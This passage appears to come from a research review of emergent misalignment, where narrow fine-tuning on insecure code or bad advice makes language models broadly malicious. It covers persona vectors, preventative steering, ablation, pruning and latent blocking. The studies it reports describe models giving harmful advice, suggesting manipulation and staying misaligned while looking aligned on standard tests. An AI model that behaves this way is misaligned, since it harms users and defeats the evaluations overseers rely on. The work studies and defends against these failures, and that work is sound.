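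Taking the answer pairs from the medical model probably didn't inflate these results. If it had given the method an advantage, the method should have worked best on the medical model, but it worked worst there. The small number of prompts is a bigger concern. Haseeb and Tahir used nine prompts to which the medical model had given both an aligned and a misaligned answer, and this selection may be why the starting rates are higher than the 27 to 35% they found on 168 other prompts. These nine are enough to establish a large drop, but not to show how far it extends to other kinds of question.

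Replacing a head's output with the original model's also removes the effects of changes outside that head, because the output depends on all earlier layers, which fine-tuning altered too. Haseeb and Tahir accept that their method doesn't identify which weight changes cause the misalignment. The heads may mostly pass on a signal that begins elsewhere.

### Swapping heads between models

Heads in the same position could still do different jobs in different models. To test this, Haseeb and Tahir moved the output of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another. They measured the effect on fixed answers rather than newly written ones, using the preference

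S = (average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer) − (the same for the aligned answer)

They then compared the donor model's heads with the original model's heads, by computing for each prompt

recovery = (S with donor's heads − S with original's heads) / (S unmodified − S with original's heads)

A recovery of 1 means the donor's heads have the same effect as the model's own, and 0 means they do no better than the original model's. For example, S averaged 0.013 in the unmodified finance model, −0.107 with the original model's heads and −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The medical model's heads therefore recovered 0.070 of the 0.120 drop, or about 0.58, close to the average of 0.59 over individual prompts.

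| Donor | Into medicine | Into finance | Into sports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Finance | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Sports | 1.19 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The finance and sports heads are almost interchangeable on average, while the medical heads are weaker substitutes. This agrees with the replacement test, where the medical model depended least on its top heads. But recovery on individual prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73, partly because the differences in the denominator can be very small.

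The swap did not include a harmless donor, and a good-advice model was the obvious one to add. If its heads also restored the preference for misaligned answers, the result would reflect fine-tuning in general. Haseeb and Tahir did use the good-advice model in a related check, where they took the five heads they had selected for the medical model and replaced the good-advice model's versions with the original model's. Its average preference barely changed, from −0.151 to −0.147, which suggests that the original model's heads don't simply push every fine-tuned model towards aligned answers.

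Haseeb and Tahir trained each model only once, so the shared positions might also change with another run. They did not trace the connections between heads and the MLPs, which a full circuit would include. They found a few shared components with similar effects and describe the heads as partially interchangeable.

### Shared weights

Pruning tests the weights more directly by setting some of them to zero. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* whether pruning a model before bad-advice training would stop the misalignment from spreading. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

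They began with a misaligned model's answers to questions from one training field, and gave each weight W the score

I = W × (slope of the loss on those answers with respect to W)

The score estimates the effect of setting W to zero. For example, if W is 0.5 and the slope is −0.02, then I is −0.01. Setting W to zero should raise the loss by about 0.01, making the misaligned answers less probable. A negative score therefore means that the weight supports those answers. Orgad and colleagues selected the weights with the most negative scores, between 0.001% and 0.01% of the total depending on the model and field, then excluded any that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

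Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every model and field tested. Pruning weights selected from one field often reduced it after training on another. Pruning random weights of the same size did not reduce it, and pruning weights that support compliance with harmful requests helped only occasionally. The weights selected on different bad-advice datasets also overlapped more with each other than with weights selected on trivia questions.

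The pruned models still learned to give bad advice in the training field about as well as unpruned ones. Nadaf's ablation during training, by contrast, prevented both the narrow behaviour and its spread, so it couldn't separate the two. The pruning result suggests that the spread depends partly on weights the narrow behaviour doesn't need. Pruning sometimes weakened other abilities. For example, Qwen2.5-14B got worse at coding when the weights selected for sports were pruned. Orgad and colleagues also report that Fierro and Roger (2026) found that weight changes from different cases of emergent misalignment align with shared directions in weight space.

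Nadaf found that these shared weights are hard to locate from the activations. Blocking weight updates that write directly into the persona subspace left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. Editing models after training also failed. In one test, Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights so that they no longer wrote into the subspace, then injected the persona directions at increasing strength. Misalignment began to rise at the same strength as in the unedited model. About 97% of the persona directions newly extracted after the edit still lay in that subspace.

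This fits the rank-1 adapter from Soligo's group, which also seemed to reach the misalignment direction only through later layers. If so, removing only the weight changes that point along the direction would miss most of the cause.

Nadaf therefore looked for a subspace shared by the weight changes in the three published bad-advice models. Preventing a new fine-tune from writing to that subspace lowered its preference for misaligned answers by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for a random subspace. The evidence is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.052 when Nadaf treats related prompts as one group. Blocking the shared subspace also greatly reduced the model's ability to portray a bad character on request, while blocking the random one did not. The shared subspace may therefore help the model represent malicious characters in general, including those it is only supposed to write about.

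## Persona vectors and interventions during training

Most of the directions described so far came from models that fine-tuning had already made malicious. In July 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey introduced persona vectors, which don't require such a model. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as "evil", that researchers find by instructing an ordinary chat model first to show the trait and then to avoid it. Because the vector exists before fine-tuning starts, researchers can also use it during training to predict or prevent misalignment.

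### Extracting the evil vector

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the procedure, and two other papers that reuse it add details.

1. Given a trait's name and a short description, a strong language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. *Steering at the Source* counts five pairs per trait and 20 questions that give the trait a chance to show.
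2. The target model answers every question under every prompt, for a total of 200 answers.
3. A judge model discards answers in which the prompt failed, such as a harmless reply to an "evil" prompt. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues describe this step in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*.
4. For each remaining answer, the researchers average the residual stream over the answer's tokens at one layer, then subtract the two group means:

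e = (mean of h over evil answers) − (mean of h over helpful answers)

5. They repeat this at several layers and keep the vector that steers the model most strongly. Chen's group tried every fourth layer and settled on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the evil vector.

The formula is the same difference in means as before, but it compares prompts rather than a fine-tuned model's aligned and misaligned answers. Nadaf also compared prompts, but had the model read the same text after each one. Here the model writes different text under each prompt, so e also reflects differences in vocabulary between a villain and a helpful assistant. An evil prompt also may not put the model in the same state as training on bad advice.

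The vector steers behaviour. In Lambert's illustration, a model steered at a strength of α = 0.5 gives slightly less ethical advice, at 1.5 it suggests manipulation, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. Strong steering also damages the text. In *Steering at the Source*, scores on MMLU, a common multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than half a point for five of the six traits tested, even at strengths where the model's answers had stopped making sense. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that an intervention has left a model undamaged.

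### Predicting a change of character

Chen's group also measured how far fine-tuning had moved a model's activations along a persona vector, and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that the two correlated strongly. It also reports the study's surprising finding that training on maths problems with invalid solutions made models more evil.

The correlation is consistent with movement along the vector producing the trait, but worse training data could also increase both the movement and the trait without one causing the other. The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models, but that didn't establish whether the latent caused misalignment.

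A persona vector can be useful for measurement even if it does not cause the trait, and Lambert describes two such uses. First, the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait. Second, training data can be screened by computing how far each example's activations differ from the original model's along the vector. This can flag examples that look harmless to a language model filtering the text.

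Nadaf used a different method to forecast misalignment from training data. He computed the first weight update that a dataset would cause, and measured how much that update would raise the model's preference for misaligned answers on unrelated prompts. Insecure code raised it more than the same code with an educational purpose in 69% of prompt groups. The measure also predicted which prompts would move most during training, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. However, the first update on ordinary harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than the update on insecure code did (cosines of 0.023 and 0.019). The measure therefore worked for comparing two versions of the same text but not for ranking different kinds of text, and a screen built on it could have rejected the harmless data first.

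### How a training-time test differs

Steering or ablating a finished model tests what its answers currently depend on, while intervening during training tests what the model learns when one way of fitting the data is blocked or made unnecessary. These tests can give different results. For example, a model might rely on a direction early in training and later learn other ways to produce the same answers. Ablating the direction after training would then have little effect.

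Nadaf found that removing his persona directions during training completely prevented the misalignment, but removing them from a finished model only partly reduced it. He concludes that the directions are necessary for the misalignment to form and account for about a third of its expression afterwards, though he allows that removing them from a finished model may just be a weaker intervention.

A problem with training-time tests, including Nadaf's, is that the intervention may stop the model from learning the bad data at all, leaving no bad behavior to spread. Nadaf's model's score for giving bad advice in the training field fell from 0.90 out of 1 to zero, though part of that drop is built into the measure, which uses the same alignment score as the general questions. A model that gave bad advice in the training field but behaved normally elsewhere would be a more convincing result.

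### Preventative steering

Chen's group proposed adding the evil vector while the model trains on bad data, and taking it away afterwards. They use the ordinary steering formula, but at every forward pass during training:

h′ = h + αe

The weights then adjust to fit the data with the vector present. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model fits the bad advice best when its activations extend 5 units along the direction. If steering supplies those 5 units, the weights don't have to. When the steering stops, the activations should be about where they began along that direction.

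Kaczér and colleagues tested preventative steering on four harmful datasets with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using α = 5. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with preventative steering, from one training run each.

| Training data | General questions, ordinary | General questions, steered | Training field, ordinary | Training field, steered |
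| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Preventative steering removed 96.6% of the emergent misalignment on average, and the answers became more coherent. With insecure code, it removed the misalignment while barely reducing the narrow behaviour, which is close to ideal. With the three kinds of bad advice, the model also learned much less of the advice itself. This may be because giving harmful advice depends partly on being a careless or malicious adviser, while writing a security flaw doesn't. General misalignment fell proportionally more than narrow misalignment in every dataset, so the vector did more than stop the model from learning.

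It is less clear that steering worked by relieving pressure on the weights. With α = 5, the formula adds five times the average difference between evil and helpful answers, twice the strength that makes a finished model extreme in Lambert's illustration. The training answers are only subtly harmful, so fitting them may require a much smaller shift. If it requires 5 units and steering supplies 20, the weights have to produce −15, and they keep doing so after the steering stops. The model would then have negative steering built into its weights, and could behave well even if ordinary training would have made it malicious by some other route.

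There is good evidence that this overcorrection happens, at least for other traits. In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers it had written itself. Training on such data shouldn't change the model, so steering had no shift to counteract. Yet steering during training lowered the model's sycophancy and hallucination scores from their normal levels to about zero. The evil score was already near zero, so the experiment couldn't detect the same effect there. One could check for it by finding the smallest α that prevents misalignment and measuring where the trained model ends up along the vector compared with the original.

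Compensation also explains why the model became more misaligned when Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a misalignment direction during training. They call this the mirror image of preventative steering. In the run where they tried two strengths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% at the lower strength and 51.2% at the higher. Together, the two experiments are fairly strong evidence that training adjusts the weights along these directions in response to what researchers add or subtract, but weaker evidence that such a direction is the main thing training changes, let alone the only thing.

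A vector can also succeed without working through the trait it is named for. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested vectors for sycophancy and hallucination on three Qwen and Llama models. Training on hallucinated answers made the models much more willing to comply with harmful requests, and adding the hallucination vector during training largely prevented this. The success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B. But the hallucination rate remained at 70% or more in every model. The vector affected refusal more than hallucination, so an evil vector could likewise prevent misalignment through something other than "evil". The comparison by Kaczér's group would be stronger if it included a random vector and a vector for an unrelated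 trait.

With the sycophancy vector, the safety benchmarks gave conflicting results. In Llama, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another set of unsafe prompts fell. Coherence didn't suffer and MMLU changed by at most about two points, so the usual capability checks would not have revealed these changes. Each setting had only one run. Tang and colleagues only partly suppressed the target traits, possibly because they steered at a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them.

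### What preventative steering costs elsewhere

Chen and Arditi compared steering during training with steering after training on a harmless task. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts that postdate its training data, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy from about 6% to 93%, but also made it hallucinate more. They reason that the model can't distinguish true but unfamiliar facts from invented ones, so training on them may teach it to make claims in general that its earlier training doesn't support.

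Both kinds of steering could return hallucination to its original level. Steering the finished model cut its accuracy on the new facts to 37%, while preventative steering left it at 79%. Steering the finished model also substantially reduced MMLU scores, but preventative steering preserved them. A likely reason is that the weights can adapt to the intervention during training, whereas steering a finished model produces activations it was not trained on.

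Kaczér and colleagues found that steering did not impair learning on two other harmless tasks. The steered model learned arithmetic with redefined symbols about as well as an ordinary fine-tune, and scored 48.8% on questions in Faroese, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary fine-tune. But steering did interfere with reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at α = 1 it learned nothing, and at α = 5 its accuracy fell to 38%. In reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, so if steering spoils those answers, there may be too few correct ones to reward. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the correct answers come from the dataset. A model given an evil system prompt instead of the vector still reached 91%, so the evil instruction alone doesn't explain the failure. Since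 reinforcement learning can also produce emergent misalignment, as it did in o3-mini, the failure limits where the method can be used.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues proposed the opposite intervention in 2025. In concept ablation fine-tuning, researchers first look for directions with principal component analysis or an SAE, interpret them, and choose the ones that represent the unwanted concept. At every forward pass during training, they remove the activation's components along the chosen directions. With perpendicular unit directions û₁ to ûₖ, this is

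h′ = h − (h · û₁)û₁ − … − (h · ûₖ)ûₖ

After training, they stop removing anything and test the model as it is.

With the ablation in place, a weight change that affects later layers only through the removed components can't alter the loss, so training doesn't favor it. Other updates could still shift those components as a side effect, which is why the test without ablation matters.

Drake and Eberstadt write that the method cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, using directions from principal component analysis, and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. These are large relative reductions, but insecure code produces little misalignment in the Qwen model even without the method. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated the original recipe on it, 4.8% of answers were misaligned, so a tenfold cut would remove only a few percentage points.

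Their own version, which ablated one misalignment direction instead of a chosen set, had a smaller effect. Perhaps a single direction covers only part of what training uses, though the models and layers also differed. Their ablation left most of the insecure coding intact, whereas Nadaf's removed the bad advice along with the broader misalignment. The preventative steering results show the same difference between code and advice. Both methods can separate the narrow behavior from the broader misalignment when that behavior is a technical fault, but have more trouble when it is itself a milder form of the bad character.

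Nadaf's result also needs a better control, because his random subspace matched the persona subspace in number of directions but not in how much of the model's activity it carried. He did rule out the possibility that removing the persona subspace worked by disturbing the assistant's ordinary character, which was plausible because the subspace overlaps with the Assistant Axis (average cosine 0.57). When he took the overlapping part out of the subspace and repeated the experiment, misalignment was still zero.

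Ablation during training is less effective against other effects of narrow fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested ablating five directions at the middle layer during training to reduce the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. The traces became modestly weaker, but substantial traces remained in every model.

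### Misalignment that returns by another route

The best test of whether blocking holds comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*. They blocked SAE latents and then kept training for much longer than usual. They chose 20 latents in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by comparing the original model with one trained on bad financial advice, and keeping latents that could make the first malicious and repair the second. They then trained again from the original model with a penalty:

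L = L_data + λ × (average of the squared unwanted changes in the 20 latents)

A change is unwanted if a latent linked to misalignment becomes more active than in the original model, or if a protective latent becomes less active. If training raises a harmful latent's activity on a token from 0.4 to 0.9, the change adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum. If training lowers it to 0.3, the change adds nothing. The sum does not restrict other changes to the model.

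After ordinary training on bad financial advice, 40% of answers to held-out general questions were misaligned. The penalty reduced this to 21% at λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% at λ = 100,000, but at the higher value 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing all layers after layer 20 reduced misalignment similarly, from 38% to 3%, without that loss of coherence.

Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment on other data. Across six fields, a penalty of intermediate strength cut misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points and the narrow bad behaviour fell by only 4%. So a model can learn to give bad advice in one field without becoming broadly misaligned, as it did with the KL penalty of Soligo's group. Blocking random latents, or those that had risen most, prevented misalignment only partially or not at all. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also found that their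 method balanced preventing misalignment and learning the task better than preventative steering did, though they were evaluating their own method.

These results cover a single pass through the data. When training continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations.

One possibility was that the latents had changed meaning, so the penalty no longer applied to the right thing. They consider this unlikely because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. That is fairly weak evidence, since a good reconstruction doesn't show that a latent still has the same effect on later layers.

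Another possible explanation was that the later layers, which the penalty doesn't reach, had learned to produce malicious answers from harmless activations. Freezing those layers didn't stop misalignment from returning, so changes in them aren't necessary for it to return.

The third explanation was that the model had learned to use other directions at layer 20 or earlier. Replacing its layer-20 activations with the original model's while it wrote its answer eliminated the misalignment, which supports this explanation. The malicious signal must already be present at that layer, but replacing the whole activation can't show which directions carry it. A new search also found more latents that could steer the model, and blocking these together with the first 20 kept misalignment consistently lower. This fits the third explanation best, but blocking more latents generally worked better anyway.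 Blocking the same number of latents from outside the new search instead would show whether the new ones really are the other directions.

The blocked latents therefore seem to be the first but not the only route by which training produces misalignment. Finding no misalignment after one pass supports a claim about that amount of training, but is little evidence of what would happen in a longer run.

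Misalignment can also persist without showing up on standard questions. *Knowingly Wrong* recounts that Dubiński's group found this after inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to misbehave to the training prompts. The models looked aligned on general questions but remained misaligned on prompts that resembled the training context. Preventative steering might avoid this problem because it adds no such instruction for the model to associate with the behaviour. *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation* reports a test of this for sycophancy, in which researchers used the inoculation prompt during evaluation. The models trained with preventative steering were less sycophantic under that prompt than the inoculated ones, although the prompt also affected how well they performed.

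## Evidence against a universal direction and a general evil persona

Most of the shared directions described so far came from models trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues found that models trained on other kinds of data, such as insecure code, often don't share them. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data and is strongest on prompts that resemble that data. In their view, explanations based on a universal misalignment direction or a general evil persona don't account for this dependence on the data.

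### Distance from the training data

Li's group trained six open-weight models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on the bad-advice datasets from Turner's group, in 12 combinations. They wanted to predict, before training, which prompts would later get malicious answers. The original test has only eight questions, so they sampled 2,000 real user prompts from the public Chatbot Arena collection. To find prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, they had a small Qwen model answer all 2,000 under an evil system prompt, and kept the 822 whose answers GPT-5.4 rated above 50 out of 100 for evilness.

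They then ran the original model on the training prompts and on the test prompts, and recorded the activation at the last token of each. With μ as the average over the training prompts, the distance of a test prompt p is

d(p) = 1 − cos(h₍p₎, μ)

For example, if μ is (3, 4), a prompt at (4, 3) has a distance of 0.04 and a prompt at (4, −3) has a distance of 1. After fine-tuning, they scored the misaligned model's answer to each prompt, sorted the prompts by distance, and averaged the scores in bins of up to 20 prompts.

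The closer bins were more evil in all 12 cases, with an average Spearman rank correlation of −0.73. In the original models it was only −0.07, so the fine-tuning created the pattern. The headline figures use the best layer for each model, but the correlation appears across many layers, so the choice of layer doesn't explain it.

The binning makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts. If each prompt's score has independent noise, a correlation of −0.23 across individual prompts becomes about −0.73 after averaging in groups of 20. Distance may therefore describe the overall trend well but predict individual answers poorly. Some of the noise comes from the grader, whose scores had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings of 200 answers.

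For the advice datasets, distance may also partly measure how open-ended a prompt is. "Write me a poem" leaves more room for malice than "translate this sentence". When GPT-5.4 rated the prompts for open-endedness, the more open-ended ones tended to lie closer to the medical, financial and sports data. They had no strong tendency to lie closer to the insecure code, so open-endedness doesn't explain that result. Comparing only prompts with similar ratings would show how much of the advice result remains.

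Another experiment suggests that closeness to the training data doesn't itself make a prompt dangerous. Li and colleagues made 200 variants of the eight standard questions by appending random tokens, which left the meaning nearly unchanged. Evilness scores still varied by an average of 52 to 74 points, depending on the model, but the variants that moved closer to the training data didn't reliably score higher. Across appended tokens and paraphrases, the correlations between score and distance ranged from −0.23 to 0.07. Distance is probably a proxy for differences in meaning or type of request, though Li and colleagues leave open why it stops predicting the scores when the meaning stays fixed.

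What did predict these changes was a direction. The group took the original model's average activation on each answer to the 822 prompts, subtracted the training average to get xᵢ, and fitted a vector w to the misaligned model's evilness scores yᵢ by minimising

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ · w − yᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

The second term keeps w small, which limits overfitting. The fitted direction had correlations of 0.53 to 0.75 with evilness under appended tokens and 0.33 to 0.42 under paraphrases. The usual mean-difference direction ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. The paper's best predictor is therefore still a single direction in activation space, although the group has to fit a new one for each model and dataset. The paper argues mainly against a universal direction, and much less against directions in general.

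### Directions from code and from advice

Li and colleagues compared mean-difference directions between copies of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and between copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They made two of the datasets in the table by rewriting the medical advice and a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences as requests for Python functions.

| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
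| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo | Medical and financial | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical and aesthetic | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical and medical as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical and aesthetic as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The first row confirms what Soligo's group found for advice datasets, and the second shows that the similarity doesn't extend to code. In the Qwen rows, the directions for dangerous medical advice and for a preference for out-of-tune recorder solos have a similarity of 0.80, even though the two datasets have almost nothing in common except their ordinary chat format. The similarity is only 0.46 between the directions for the medical advice and for the same advice translated into code. In this comparison, the format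 of the training data affects the direction more than its content does.

Format also affects how much misalignment the data causes. Across the models and datasets tested, the code versions were on average 52.5% less effective at causing misalignment than the chat versions. However, the rewriting changed more than the format. In one example, the original insecure code just contains a faulty pattern for checking web addresses, while the advice version adds that fixing the fault would be "unnecessary fussiness". The advice states a careless attitude that the code only implies, and this might matter more than whether the answer is written in Python.

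The low cosines could mean that code-trained and advice-trained models become malicious through different internal routes. The models may also share a route that the mean differences obscure because they also reflect differences in format. For example, in a two-dimensional space where the first coordinate represents malice and the second represents code-like writing, the directions (1, −0.3) and (1, 3) have the same malice component but a cosine of only 0.03.

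The second possibility is a realistic concern for insecure code, because models trained on it often answer ordinary questions with code. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measures misalignment by counting how many answers to non-coding prompts contain code or refer to insecure patterns. It also computes its direction by comparing the fine-tuned and original models at the last token of each prompt. A direction found this way could mostly mean "about to write code". Dubiński and colleagues avoid part of the problem by removing answers that are substantial Python before they calculate a misalignment rate. The prompt Li's group used to grade evilness has no separate label for code.

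Directions from code-trained models may also be noisy. In Nadaf's insecure-code models, the highest misalignment rate was about 5%, with an interval from 0 to 15%. At a rate of 3%, 400 answers contain about 12 misaligned ones, a small sample for estimating a vector with thousands of components. Noise pulls the cosines between directions towards zero. The direction from the model trained on rewritten medical data would be less noisy if that model gave more misaligned answers. A fair comparison would therefore use the same number of misaligned answers from each model, all in plain prose and of similar length.

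Format may not be the only reason that misalignment directions differ. Hunter's post, *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, compares six steering vectors from copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The vectors from two independent medical models had a cosine similarity of 0.85, and those from the finance and sports models had 0.75. But the average medical vector was at an angle of 100 degrees to the average of the vectors from a model trained on helpful but profane answers and a model trained on malicious data. The finance and sports vectors also formed a separate cluster from the medical ones, which conflicts with the high similarity that Soligo's group found in Qwen2.5-14B. These figures need confirmation because the post is a draft, and its introduction still describes a dominant shared component that its results contradict.

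Hunter's steering results also show that low cosine similarity is a poor guide to a vector's effects. The profanity and malicious vectors reached 57 to 64% effectiveness when added to the advice models, despite pointing in unrelated directions. The advice vectors reached only 12 to 15% when added to the profanity and malicious models. Hunter suggests that the profanity and malicious training produced representations that generalize better. Since different groups trained the two sets of models, differences in training could also explain the asymmetry.

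Comparisons of weights suggest that misaligned models have more in common. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the weight changes from different narrow tasks have high cosine similarities and lie in shared low-dimensional subspaces. Models interpolated between two misaligned models also stayed harmful. A model halfway between the two keeps everything their weight changes share and half of what is unique to each. Its harmfulness is therefore some evidence for a shared part, although half of each separate change might also be enough to cause harm. Gupta and colleagues object that without a direct intervention, the study can't show that misalignment needs the shared subspace.

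### Ablating another model's direction

Li's group ablated misalignment directions, one at a time, at layer 32 of the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Without ablation, the model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating the model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

If both models depended on the same direction, either ablation should have reduced misalignment, so the result counts against the idea that removing any misaligned model's direction can repair any other. Drake and Eberstadt also found that, in Qwen2.5-32B, removing a code-trained model's direction failed to repair a model trained on medical advice. Failures in two model families are stronger evidence than a failure in one, though only Olmo got worse.

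It's a much weaker basis for concluding that the two Olmo models share nothing. In the toy example, take an activation of (2, −2) in the medical model, which has some malice and is unlike code. Ablating the medical direction (1, −0.3) reduces the malice coordinate from 2 to about −0.4, while ablating the code direction (1, 3) raises it to 2.4. The activation has a negative component along the code direction because its prose style outweighs its malice, so removing that component adds some of the code direction, including its malice. Ablation can therefore have opposite effects on misalignment even when both directions contain the same malicious part.

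Ablating the code direction could also have removed something protective. The GPT-4o follow-up found latents that restrain misalignment in a model already disposed to it, and the code direction may overlap with similar representations in Olmo. Running the same ablation on the original Olmo model would help test this. If that model also became misaligned, the result would be more informative about damage to its safeguards than about how emergent misalignment works.

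The test covers one model, one layer and one foreign direction, and it has no control, such as a direction for an unrelated contrast. Olmo's starting rate of 4.48% is also low, so the fall to 1.30% is a small absolute change. The starting rate is no higher than the rates Gupta and colleagues got from Llama-3.1-8B after harmless but unusual training, although rates from different models and graders are hard to compare. The rise to 15.28% is large enough to take seriously, and gibberish doesn't explain it because the measure counts only coherent answers. It would help to repeat the experiment in a model with 30 or 40% misalignment, and to ablate the medical direction in the code-trained model.

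### Models told to be evil

Fine-tuned models are more evil on prompts near their training data. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a general evil persona should be evil everywhere, so they compared the fine-tuned models with original models that were only prompted to be evil. One group got a system prompt telling them to be evil, and another got eight examples of evil answers before each prompt. They used all 2,000 Chatbot Arena prompts because they had selected the subset of 822 using evil system prompts. For every model, they measured how far the prompts were from the insecure-code data.

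| Model | Trained on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Average correlation | −0.75 | −0.08 | 0.43 |
| Average evilness (0 to 100) | 27.7 | 49.9 | 17.5 |

In models with an evil prompt, the correlation with distance averages −0.08, but it is close to zero only in Qwen3.5. It is negative in Olmo and positive in Gemma, with about the same strength. After fine-tuning, by contrast, the correlation is negative in all four models. With only four models, the averages for prompting are very uncertain. The comparison also seems to favour fine-tuning slightly, because the group appears to have kept the layers from its main analysis, which it had chosen for the strength of the correlation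 after fine-tuning.

Even a perfectly consistent difference wouldn't rule out personas. The prompted models never saw the insecure code, so there is no reason for their behaviour to depend on how closely a prompt resembles it. Fine-tuning teaches a model in particular contexts, and a persona learned there could be more active in similar contexts than elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence against a complete and permanent switch to an evil character, but few of the persona results in GPT-4o require such a switch. The misaligned models there still gave many aligned answers, and latent #10 distinguished them better on the misalignment test prompts than on unrelated instructions.

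A better test would measure how active a persona latent is on each prompt. If its activity falls with distance from the training data and predicts evilness among prompts at the same distance, the training data may act through the persona. If distance predicts evilness and the latent's activity doesn't improve the prediction, that would count against the persona account.

### Latent #10 and the split between code and advice

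Wang and colleagues found that latent #10 becomes more active in GPT-4o after training on either insecure code or bad advice. This finding can be true alongside the near-zero cosine similarity between the code and medical directions in Olmo, although the two seem to conflict.

One latent may be only a small part of a mean difference. Suppose the code and medical directions both have length 1 and a component of 0.3 along a shared latent's direction. That component adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to their cosine, which a small negative contribution from the remaining components could cancel. The latent could still have a large effect on behaviour, since later layers may respond much more strongly to some directions than to others.

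The other latents whose activation rose in GPT-4o also differed between datasets. A shared latent and several dataset-specific ones therefore explain the GPT-4o evidence better than a single cause does. This explanation is also compatible with most of what Li's group found.

The models themselves may also differ. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced 20% misaligned answers in GPT-4o but very little misalignment in several Qwen2.5 models. Perhaps it activates a toxic persona in GPT-4o and mostly a coding habit in the other models. Evidence that code and advice share a latent comes only from GPT-4o, because Vetter's group studied four open-weight models using medical, legal and security advice, all in the same question-and-answer form.

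Running both tests in the same model could show whether the two findings conflict. The claim that the two misaligned models have no shared mechanism would be wrong if an SAE for Olmo contained a persona latent whose activation rose after both kinds of training, and returning it to its original level repaired both models. If no such latent existed, the GPT-4o result would look more like something specific to that model.

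### Traces of the training topic

Another doubt concerns the models themselves. Julian Minder and colleagues argue in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrowly fine-tuned models carry a strong, constant imprint of their training topic, and are therefore poor stand-ins for models with broader training. They compared activations in each fine-tuned model with those in the original, using the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts:

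δⱼ = average of (h in the fine-tuned model − h in the original model) at token j

δ often revealed the topic of the training data, even though none of these texts had any special connection to it. A model that changed only on relevant prompts should show little difference on such texts. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, a method for translating δ into words produced "stocks", "investments" and "options". When the researchers added δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling risk to make returns.

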